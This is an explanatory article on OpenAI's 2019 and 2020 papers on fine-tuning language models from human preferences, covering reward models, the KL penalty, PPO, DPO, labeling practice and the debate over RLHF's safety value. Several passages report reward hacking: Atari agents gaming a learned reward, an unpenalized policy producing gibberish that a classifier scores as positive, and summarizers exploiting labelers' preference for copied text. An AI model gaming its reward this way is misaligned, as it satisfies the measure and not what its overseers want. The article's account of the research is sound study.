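# Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences: OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 Papers

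## From Atari games to text: the background and the aims

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI researchers published two papers on training language models (programs that write text) from people's judgments of what the models wrote. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that score highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried this on OpenAI's GPT-2. About 5,000 judgments were enough to make it continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, but with 60,000 judgments its summaries were mostly sentences copied from the source. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*,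 used larger models and worked much more closely with their labelers, the people paid to judge outputs. The labelers preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones, but optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score made the summaries worse.

### Learning a reward from video clips

The method came from work on simulated robots and video games. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error using a reward, a number that grades what the agent does. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. A task like scrambling an egg has no built-in score, and a robot trained on a rough formula based on its sensor readings will often score well without doing what the formula's writer wanted. Having a person grade every action is also impractical, because agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

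In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on a reward learned from human judgments of its behavior. Three processes run in parallel. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the predicted reward. The system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior, and the person picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare. A neural network that predicts the reward is fitted to all the choices so far. As with Elo ratings in chess, the difference in predicted reward between two clips determines the estimated probability that a person prefers one to the other. The researchers asked people to compare clips rather than score them because they found that people were much more consistent at comparing.

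The method needed surprisingly few labels. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm, but in Qbert it never learned to beat the first level. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, a task with no true reward to match, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. Human labor for about 5,000 labels cost an estimated $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

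When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward network had no data on the situations the agent reached later. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on forever. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. The two text papers applied this advice in quite different ways.

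In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents first to imitate expert demonstrations and then from comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues later used the same order for summaries. The Atari agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but some showed reward hacking, where an agent collects predicted reward without doing what the person wanted.

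### What pretraining changed

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. Pretraining means training a network only to make this prediction, on a very large body of text with no human labels. The GPT-2 version in the 2019 paper had 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was pretrained on WebText, a large collection of web pages. Such a model is already what reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

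The robots in the 2017 work started with no skills, so the first clips people compared showed only random movement. GPT-2 already writes fluent English before people label any samples. It also represents much of what the English means. As evidence, Ziegler and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network trained only to generate text can learn to classify sentiment from very few labeled examples. The reward model starts from the same pretrained network, so it doesn't have to learn from the labels what cheerful prose is, only that people want it for this task.

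That account fits the style tasks well, because 5,000 comparisons worked as well as 20,000 there, but it fits summarization less well. Plausibly, the model needs fewer labels when it already has a clear representation of the quality people want, and it probably represents "a good summary" less clearly than "happy."

The method's history offers some support for the same view. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and both text papers, recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he tried the method on language models as early as mid-2017, two years before the results. He used LSTMs, an older kind of network, and the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year and was convinced that language was the most important place to study the method, started a larger team in 2018, which worked in parallel with the development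 of GPT-2. One abandoned prototype is weak evidence, since it was not a controlled experiment.

### The tasks and the yardsticks

The 2019 paper has four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model gets an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and writes the next 24 tokens. Labelers pick the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. The two summarization tasks use the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which pairs news articles with human-written summaries, and the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. TL;DR stands for "too long; didn't read," and people who write long posts often add a short summary under that label. The researchers treat summarizing as a kind of continuation too, by putting "TL;DR:" after the text and letting the model go on writing.

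Stiennon and colleagues trained only on the Reddit posts and kept the news articles to test whether the skill carried over. They filtered about 3 million posts to 123,169, choosing forums that a general reader can follow and posts whose own summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. The length limit was meant to reduce the effect of summary length on the comparisons.

Both papers compare their models' summaries with summaries from the same few sources. The reference summary is the human-written one that comes with the text. The zero-shot model is the pretrained model with no further training, and the supervised baseline is that model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower dataset) only to imitate reference summaries. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of the text. ROUGE automatically scores a summary by how many of the reference summary's words and short word sequences it contains.

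Lead-3, which uses an article's first three sentences as its summary, is hard to beat on news because reporters put the main points first. On CNN/Daily Mail, Ziegler and colleagues measured an average ROUGE of 31.6 for lead-3, 31.1 for a supervised baseline trained on the whole training set, and 20.6 for the zero-shot model. Lead-3's strength on news is largely why the 2020 team moved to Reddit, where human judges rate simple copying poorly.

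### Earlier rewards for text

Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to text before, mostly with rewards that a program can compute, such as ROUGE for summaries and BLEU, a similar overlap score, for translation. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at about the same time as the first OpenAI paper, tested how well ROUGE works as a reward by comparing it with human ratings. The study used 500 news articles with five summaries each, and five crowd workers rated every summary. ROUGE ranks whole systems reliably when its scores are averaged over many articles. But training a model requires comparing different summaries of the same article, and for that the simplest version of ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings. More than half of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE were not good according to the raters.

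Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward on the ratings themselves, which raised the correlation to about 0.5, and used it to train summarizers. In one test they trained the same system twice, once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. Three readers gave the learned-reward summary the higher rating on 75% of the articles and the ROUGE summary on 15%, even though the ROUGE-trained system had better ROUGE scores. The test covered only twenty articles, but the result was consistent with the correlations. Ziegler and colleagues credit this work as the more detailed study of CNN/Daily Mail. Their own work covered more kinds of task and used more labels and much larger networks.

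The OpenAI papers also draw on *Sequence Tutor* (2016), by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, which used rules of music theory as a reward. Such a reward leaves out most of what makes a sequence good, and a model trained only to maximize it can forget the rest. To prevent this, *Sequence Tutor* used KL control, which penalizes the new model for departing from the originally trained one. The penalty is based on KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Both OpenAI papers subtract a penalty of this kind from the reward.

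### What the authors were after

The near-term aim was a better training target. Stiennon and colleagues list problems with imitation. Training a model to predict human text penalizes it no more for inventing a fact than for choosing the wrong synonym. The model also has to imitate bad examples along with good ones. For example, one post in their paper is by a 20-year-old man about to go on his first ever date. He explains that he had a girlfriend for three years but they never actually dated. His TL;DR begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship," which would make a reader who hadn't seen the post think he was getting over a breakup. The supervised baseline learns from thousands of summaries like this one.

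The longer-term aim was safety. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the first paper, described the goal as moving safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans." These techniques included debate and amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI assistants that handle the parts, and a new model learns from the result. Both are ways for people to supervise work they could not check alone, and both need models that can use language, which an agent trained only to play Pong cannot do. Ziegler and colleagues did not think language models were ready for these schemes in full. They also said they expected the method to improve what models can do, as well as their safety.

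Summarization was a convenient place to start because the stakes are low and anyone can catch an invented fact by reading the article. Stiennon and colleagues expected mistakes to become subtler and more dangerous as systems improved, and they wanted the technique to work before then.

### From summaries to assistants

Two years later, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summarization to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface. They state that their method follows the two earlier papers. Only about 4% of the customers' requests were for summarization. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the full GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3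 billion parameters. ChatGPT came out of the same line of work at the end of 2022.

Companies still use human comparisons to build models, but the comparisons play a smaller role. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" first among the jobs that its crowd workers do, though the goal of this stage of training is behavior that fits a written constitution. For reasoning and for agents that carry out tasks, the dominant method now rewards results that a program can check, such as a correct answer or code that passes its tests, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Where no such check exists, developers also use rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria that another language model grades (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026).

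### Did it help safety?

People who share the authors' worries about AI disagree on whether this work helped. Christiano defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, he says, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no reason to care about its deeper problems, such as outputs that look good to the judge but aren't. He argues that building the basic version made those problems real enough to study, and that debate needs the same parts. He thinks each piece of RLHF research must be shown to address an important failure before it counts as an advance in safety.

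Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the main effect had been commercial. He said RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought roughly $10 billion in extra investment in capabilities. He thought it was not obvious that others would have done it soon, since the only capabilities-focused lab to have built its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, staffed in large part by the same people. He added that defenders had earlier argued that their work on RLHF mattered because it might well not happen without them, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the commercial boom was coming anyway.

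Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was an easy-to-use conversational product built on a much-improved model, and that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The two then moved closer on the size of the damage. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once it was clear that Habryka meant $10 billion out of a total of $200 to $500 billion. He guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release, and he put the effect of his own work from 2017 to 2020 at a few days. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment because more of it goes directly toward general AI. The objection Christiano finds most compelling is that most of the follow-up work to RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3 and seems to have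 started working only with later models, which would mean the early start helped less than he had hoped.

Much of this depends on whether good demonstrations alone would have produced a comparable assistant. A later comment in the thread cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as a product built without RLHF that was not commercially viable, but that claim relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Ouyang and colleagues provide firmer evidence. They found that labelers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time over a baseline trained only on demonstrations. That is a real advantage, though a preference rate is weak evidence of whether a product will catch on. It also doesn't show how well a model would have done if the money spent on comparisons had gone to extra demonstrations instead. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to test this in 2020 but could not afford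 to collect the data.

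## The training procedure: a learned reward and a penalty for drifting

Both papers use the same loop: sample outputs, collect human comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and train the policy on its scores. The reward model makes this practical by scoring outputs that people haven't labeled. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 labels per task, but their policy generated 2 million outputs during training, and each needed a score.

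### Turning choices into scores

In 2019, labelers saw four outputs for the same prompt and chose one. Reading the prompt takes time, so showing four outputs instead of two gets more out of each reading. A new final layer on the pretrained network produces a single number r(x, y), the reward model's score for an output y to a prompt x. Training then minimizes this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,[\log p_b], \qquad p_b = \frac{\exp r(x, y_b)}{\exp r(x, y_0) + \exp r(x, y_1) + \exp r(x, y_2) + \exp r(x, y_3)}$$

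y_0 to y_3 are the four outputs, y_b is the one the labeler chose, and p_b is the probability the reward model gives to that choice. The 2019 paper omits the minus sign, which has to be a typo, because minimizing the printed formula would give the labelers' favorites the lowest scores.

Stiennon and colleagues showed labelers two summaries at a time, which simplifies the loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\right]$$

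The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives one summary a score of 1.2 and the other 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability that the labeler chose the first summary is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler did choose it and 1.31 if not, and training changes the scores much more in the second case. The 2019 formula gives the same result when there are only two options. If there were three other outputs with a score of 0.2 instead of one, the probability of the first output would be 0.48.

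The reward model's training loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Both teams therefore set the zero point in a separate step. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted them so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

### Training the policy

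The reward model scores only finished outputs. Both papers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to turn this score into changes in the probabilities of individual tokens. The policy generates a batch of outputs, and a network called the value function predicts each output's final score from the text so far. PPO makes tokens more likely when the result is better than predicted and less likely when it is worse. To limit the size of each update, PPO gives no further gain for moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its value when the output was generated.

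That limit applies to one batch at a time. Thousands of small updates can still take the policy a long way from where it began, so both papers also subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The policy being trained is π, the starting model is ρ, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. If π is ten times as likely as ρ to produce an output, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracts about 0.12 from the reward. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats.

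The log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the code can apply the penalty token by token and add the reward model's score at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reimplementation of the 2019 code, gives an example in which GPT-2 continues "usually" with ", he would." An update nearly doubles the probability of "would," from 2.1% to 3.9%, and makes the comma and "he" slightly less likely. The post's arithmetic omits a minus sign. With the sign restored and β at 0.15, the penalty subtracts 0.095 for "would" and adds 0.056 for the other two tokens, so a score of 0.4 becomes a reward of 0.36.

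### What the penalty is for

Both papers give two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety, because a policy that puts all its probability on one output receives a large deduction. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model learned from, since the reward model's scores mean little on other text. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers only about style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

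They also trained a model without the penalty to write text that a sentiment classifier would rate as positive. It continued three unrelated story openings with the same string: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive. With only a bonus for variety in place of the penalty, the model still produced gibberish, though it was somewhat more varied, with "Love this ride instantly" appearing again and again. So the penalty has to pull the policy toward ordinary English, not just encourage variety.

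The mathematics shows how it does this. For a given reward and β, the policy that maximizes the average of R has a simple form:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,\,y)/\beta}$$

Under the best policy, each output's probability is proportional to its original probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Take a prompt with only two possible outputs. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the second output's weight is 0.1 × e², or 0.74, against 0.9 for the first, so its probability rises to about 45%. At β = 0.1 it rises to over 99.9%. The best policy at β = 0.5 still produces the worse output more than half the time, because always producing the better one would bring a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.15. That is worse than not training, which gives an average reward of 0.1 and no penalty.

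Gibberish has almost no probability under ρ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small even when no single token is impossible. A fluent sentence is therefore far more probable than gibberish at the start of training, and only a very large reward for gibberish or a very small β can reverse this.

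Calculating this optimum exactly would require summing over every possible output, which is infeasible for real text, so PPO only approximates it. In a test with a small GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from ρ and reweighting them. PPO was still well short of this estimate after 2 million training continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap.

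Two runs with the same β but different random seeds can end up with quite different KL divergences from the starting model. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL divergence, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and let a controller adjust β. The controller computes the gap between the current KL divergence and the target as a fraction of the target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes β by a tenth of that fraction. With a target of 10 nats and a current value of 15, the gap of 0.5 is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%.

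### The style experiments

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method with a known reward. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its scores in place of the labelers' judgments, always marking the highest-scoring continuation as the preferred one. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score.

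They then trained with real labelers, which took far fewer comparisons. After 5,000 comparisons, the sentiment model beat the zero-shot model on 88% of excerpts and the descriptiveness model beat it on 86%, in a final evaluation where three labelers voted on each of 1,024 book excerpts. The lower number of labels doesn't mean that people are easier to learn from than a classifier, because the classifier test used a model about a sixth of the size and measured how closely training could approach the best available result, which is a harder standard than beating the zero-shot model.

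The comparison between the two sentiment models is more informative. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained on the classifier for 77% of excerpts. The printed samples suggest why. In one excerpt, a character named Ailia rises calmly to her feet in front of a man named Gunnar. The classifier-trained model continues with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it," which reads like a happy customer's review. The model trained on human choices has Gunnar smile at Ailia and wait for her to smile back, which fits the story better.

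But the model does rely on smiles. Some form of the word appears in seven of the nine continuations the paper prints for it. The win rates come from the same pool of labelers whose choices trained the models, so they show that the models learned what these people pick, but are much weaker evidence that the stories improved. Small differences between runs also mean little, because the researchers had no estimate of how much results vary from run to run. When a descriptiveness model trained on 2,500 comparisons did badly, they attributed it to chance in the reinforcement learning.

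### The night the sign flipped

During the project, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R would give −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the policy both for bad outputs and for moving away from normal text, and usually produces gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The paper's account implies that the two reversals of the penalty canceled out, leaving −r − β log(π/ρ). Training then pushed the policy toward the outputs that the reward model scored lowest, while the penalty still kept its English fluent.

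The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, even cheerful ones. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and found out only after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

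Gibberish would have been obvious and fairly harmless. The bug shows that the KL penalty keeps the text fluent whatever the reward favors. It also shows that a reward model good enough to steer a language model toward what people want can also be used to steer it toward what they most dislike.

### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues kept the loop and the penalty but changed much of the rest.

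| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-3 style, 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Start of the main summarization runs | Pretrained model | Supervised baseline |
| Outputs per comparison | 4 | 2 |
| Value function | Shares a network with the policy | Separate network |
| β for summaries | 0.03 (Reddit), 0.1 (news) | 0.05 |
| Outputs written during PPO | 2 million | 1 million |

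The policy starts from the supervised baseline, so it can already write a passable Reddit summary before reinforcement learning begins. The reward model also starts from this baseline, and the KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved from it. In 2019, the main summarization models started from GPT-2 and learned to summarize only from the labelers' choices.

A separate value network protects the policy early in training, when the value function's predictions are poor and large corrections to a shared network can damage the language skills the policy gained in pretraining. In a direct comparison, separate networks reached clearly higher reward than a shared one. Separation also let Stiennon and colleagues start the value function as a copy of the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries. The extra network takes more memory, since the policy, the value function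 and the reward model are all the same size. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

### Can other people reproduce it?

The training procedure can mostly be reproduced, although small details matter a lot. For the 2019 style tasks, Hugging Face ran the original code alongside its own version and got nearly identical learning curves. Part of the original data was lost or corrupted, so the team substituted similar datasets.

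The most surprising detail concerned Adam, the standard rule for setting the size of each parameter update. Adam includes a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and the two main programming libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, put it in slightly different places. With the same settings, PyTorch's version takes larger steps early in training. Early in one test, its policy had moved about six times as far, measured by KL divergence, as the original's, and the problem was worse with a larger GPT-2. The team matched OpenAI's learning curves after writing its own TensorFlow-style Adam. It failed to reproduce the 2019 summarizers, whose training it found slow and brittle.

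In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 paper's training using the human comparisons OpenAI had released and open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. As in the original, larger models made more accurate reward models and better final summaries. Their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, so this result confirms that the training works and scales, but it doesn't independently confirm what people prefer.

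They list more than twenty details that can affect the result, and some are easy to get wrong:

- The reward model learns to score a summary only at the token that marks its end. A summary that never ends has no meaningful score, so the code gives it a fixed −1, which also teaches the policy to stop.
- Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise the same text gets a different probability each time, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.
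- Rescaling the rewards within each batch led to shorter summaries that the judge liked less. At equal lengths, the difference mostly disappeared.

Two of the smallest models failed, drifting about 50 and 85 nats from their starting point, compared with 18 for OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter policy at the same β of 0.05. They had a higher penalized reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time.

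### Dropping the reward model, or the penalty

The formula for the optimal policy also works in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it is infeasible to compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt, and the two-way loss depends only on that difference. In the earlier example at β = 0.5, the second output's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.451 and the first's fell from 0.9 to 0.549. Half the logarithm of each ratio gives 0.753 and −0.247, and the difference is 1, which is the gap between the two rewards.

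Putting this into the 2020 loss gives one that involves only the policy and the starting model:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons with this loss. It needs no separate reward model, value function or new outputs during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on summarization and single-turn dialogue. The simplification may have a drawback. Huang and colleagues found that DPO's implied rewards predicted human choices on new pairs of summaries less accurately than an ordinary reward model did at all three model sizes.

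DPO still contains the KL penalty, which is implicit in its comparison with the starting model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the penalty also remains standard with an explicit learned reward because, as Ziegler and colleagues said, the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors.

The disagreement is about tasks where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) also sets β to 0, for simplicity. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the clearest argument for dropping the penalty, which is that it suits a reward model that learned from the starting model's outputs, but a correct answer is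 still correct however far the model has moved.

That argument removes only one of the original reasons for the penalty, which is still useful for keeping outputs varied. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty in long training runs on reasoning tasks because it stabilizes training and stops the outputs from becoming too alike. To leave room for improvement, it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that one common PPO variant got worse over training without a KL penalty when the only reward came at the end. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had just written the outputs, so it worked more like PPO's own limit on updates than like the 2019 penalty, which measured distance from the original model.

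## What the labelers rewarded, and how the labeling was rebuilt

The 2019 summarizers did very well with the pool of labelers that had trained them. For the final evaluation, Ziegler and colleagues took 1,024 texts from each dataset and had three labelers vote on the summaries of each one. The model trained with 60,000 labels beat the human-written reference summary on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. But against lead-3, a rule that copies the first three sentences of the text, it won only 45% of the time on Reddit and 40% on news. It would be odd for a really good summarizer to beat human writers so often and still lose to lead-3.

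### A model that copies

The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

The policy varied what it copied. On news, 78% of its summaries began with the article's first three words, but this fell to 1.4% when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". On Reddit, the figure fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay." The zero-shot model skips these openings too, so the reward model may have taught the policy only to copy.

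Copying has an advantage because copied sentences are usually true. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries per model and dataset, and counted a summary as accurate if the source supported everything in it. The table shows their counts beside the share of copied sentences, which comes from OpenAI's post about the paper.

| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Accurate, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, news |
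|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4% | 6/30 | 8% | 6/30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 8/30 | 16% | 19/30 |
| Supervised baseline, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 11/30 | 30% | 20/30 |
| GPT-2, then 60,000 labels | 71% | 26/30 | 98% | 29/30 |

The supervised baseline did paraphrase, but it often swapped names or merged several sentences into a false one. With only 30 summaries per cell, the difference between 8 and 11 means little, but the one between 8 and 26 is far too large to be chance.

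### Why copying won

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One, which doesn't assume that labelers cut corners, is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told labelers that a summary is bad if it includes information that isn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied even before fine-tuning. Labelers picked those summaries because they were accurate, so fine-tuning made copying more common.

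But accuracy alone doesn't explain why the reference summaries lost so badly. The researchers thought the references were accurate and captured the overall message better. If they were right, a careful labeler had little reason to prefer copied sentences almost every time, so they suspected that labelers were taking a shortcut. To check a paraphrase, a labeler has to read the original text and work out whether the summary follows from it, but can spot a copied sentence at a glance. A labeler in a hurry can use the rule that OpenAI's post states as "if the summary copies, then select it."

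The researchers inferred this shortcut from the results and report no timings or interviews that would confirm it. On Reddit, the model trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of posts. This fits their view that data quality was the bottleneck, though differences between training runs could also explain it.

Careless labelers were also hard to catch because the task is ambiguous. Labelers often had to choose among four flawed summaries. One might leave out an important point, while another got a detail wrong. Careful labelers weigh such flaws differently, so disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, because two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both exist.

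### Labels due in half an hour

The labeling process made all this harder to notice. To keep the reward model accurate as the policy changed, Ziegler and colleagues used online collection for their main summarizers: they kept sending the current policy's outputs to labelers during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. They requested labels fastest at the start, so three-quarters of the labels due during training had to arrive by its halfway point. If labels fell behind, training paused. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, typically had about 30 minutes to return an answer.

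Online collection seemed to help. When both models were trained with 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the online model to the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. The offline model's labels covered only GPT-2's original outputs. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its results table. The style tasks showed no such gain.

Scale checked quality with benchmark questions, which were comparisons that several trusted labelers had agreed on. It mixed these in with the real work and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But because the turnaround was half an hour, a poor labeler's choices could already be in the reward model by the time Scale spotted the problem.

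A second weakness of the benchmarks was that all their summaries came from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, the real questions stopped resembling the benchmark ones, so a labeler could in principle tell which questions were benchmarks. GPT-2 also rarely copied whole sentences, so the benchmarks probably showed little about how a labeler would treat a copied summary.

Even the offline runs used labels collected under the same time pressure, because the team had assumed it would need online collection. The 2019 experiments therefore can't show how well slower, more careful labeling would have worked.

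For their next project, the researchers proposed collecting labels in batches. The team collects a large set of labels, trains the reward model on it, freezes the reward model while the policy trains, and then collects another set from the new policy. The reward model is still trained on the newer policy's outputs, and the team has time to check the labels before using them. Batches also simplify the software, since a bug in any one part of the online system broke the whole run.

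### How often people agreed

The 2019 data already contained some evidence of the mismatch. Labelers chose the best of four outputs, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, an author and a labeler agreed 38% of the time, two labelers 46%, and two authors 61%. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 46% for an author and a labeler, but that seems to be the figure for two labelers, taken from the wrong row.

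On summaries, the labelers agreed with each other more than with the authors. On the sentiment task, they agreed with each other 38% of the time and with the authors 44% of the time. The labelers may have shared a rule for judging summaries that the authors didn't use, but this is only weak evidence, because the figures involving authors have a standard error of about five points.

Stiennon and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and that researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Those numbers look far better than the 2019 ones, but with two summaries to choose from, chance agreement is 50%. A simple correction is to subtract chance and divide by the most that anyone could score above it:

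$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

| Reddit summaries | Chance | Labelers with researchers | Corrected | Researchers with each other | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25% | 38% | 17% | 61% | 48% |
| 2020 | 50% | 77% | 54% | 73% | 46% |

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally in both years, so judging summaries doesn't seem to have become much easier. Labelers' agreement with researchers roughly tripled. The two years aren't strictly comparable, because the task was to choose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, and the 2020 figures exclude cases where either person was indifferent. The 77% covers only pairs of summaries written by the smaller supervised baseline. Over the whole training set, the estimate is 73%, or 46% after correction, still far above the 17% in 2019.

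### Rebuilding the process

The 2020 team improved the labeling mostly by managing the labelers more closely. According to OpenAI's post about the project, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. Some came through Scale again, and others came through the freelancing site Upwork and another labeling company, Lionbridge.

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and argued over their disagreements with a few early hires before writing instructions. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance, starting with whether it captures the essence of the post. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept only labelers who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement, but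 working faster did not increase their pay.

Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant. This exposes summaries that make sense only to someone who already knows the story. For example, a labeler who read "First date after 3 years in a relationship" would probably write that the man is dating again, and then learn from the post that this is his first date ever. Writing the interpretation first also makes the copying shortcut less useful, because labelers have to understand the summary before they can compare it with the post.

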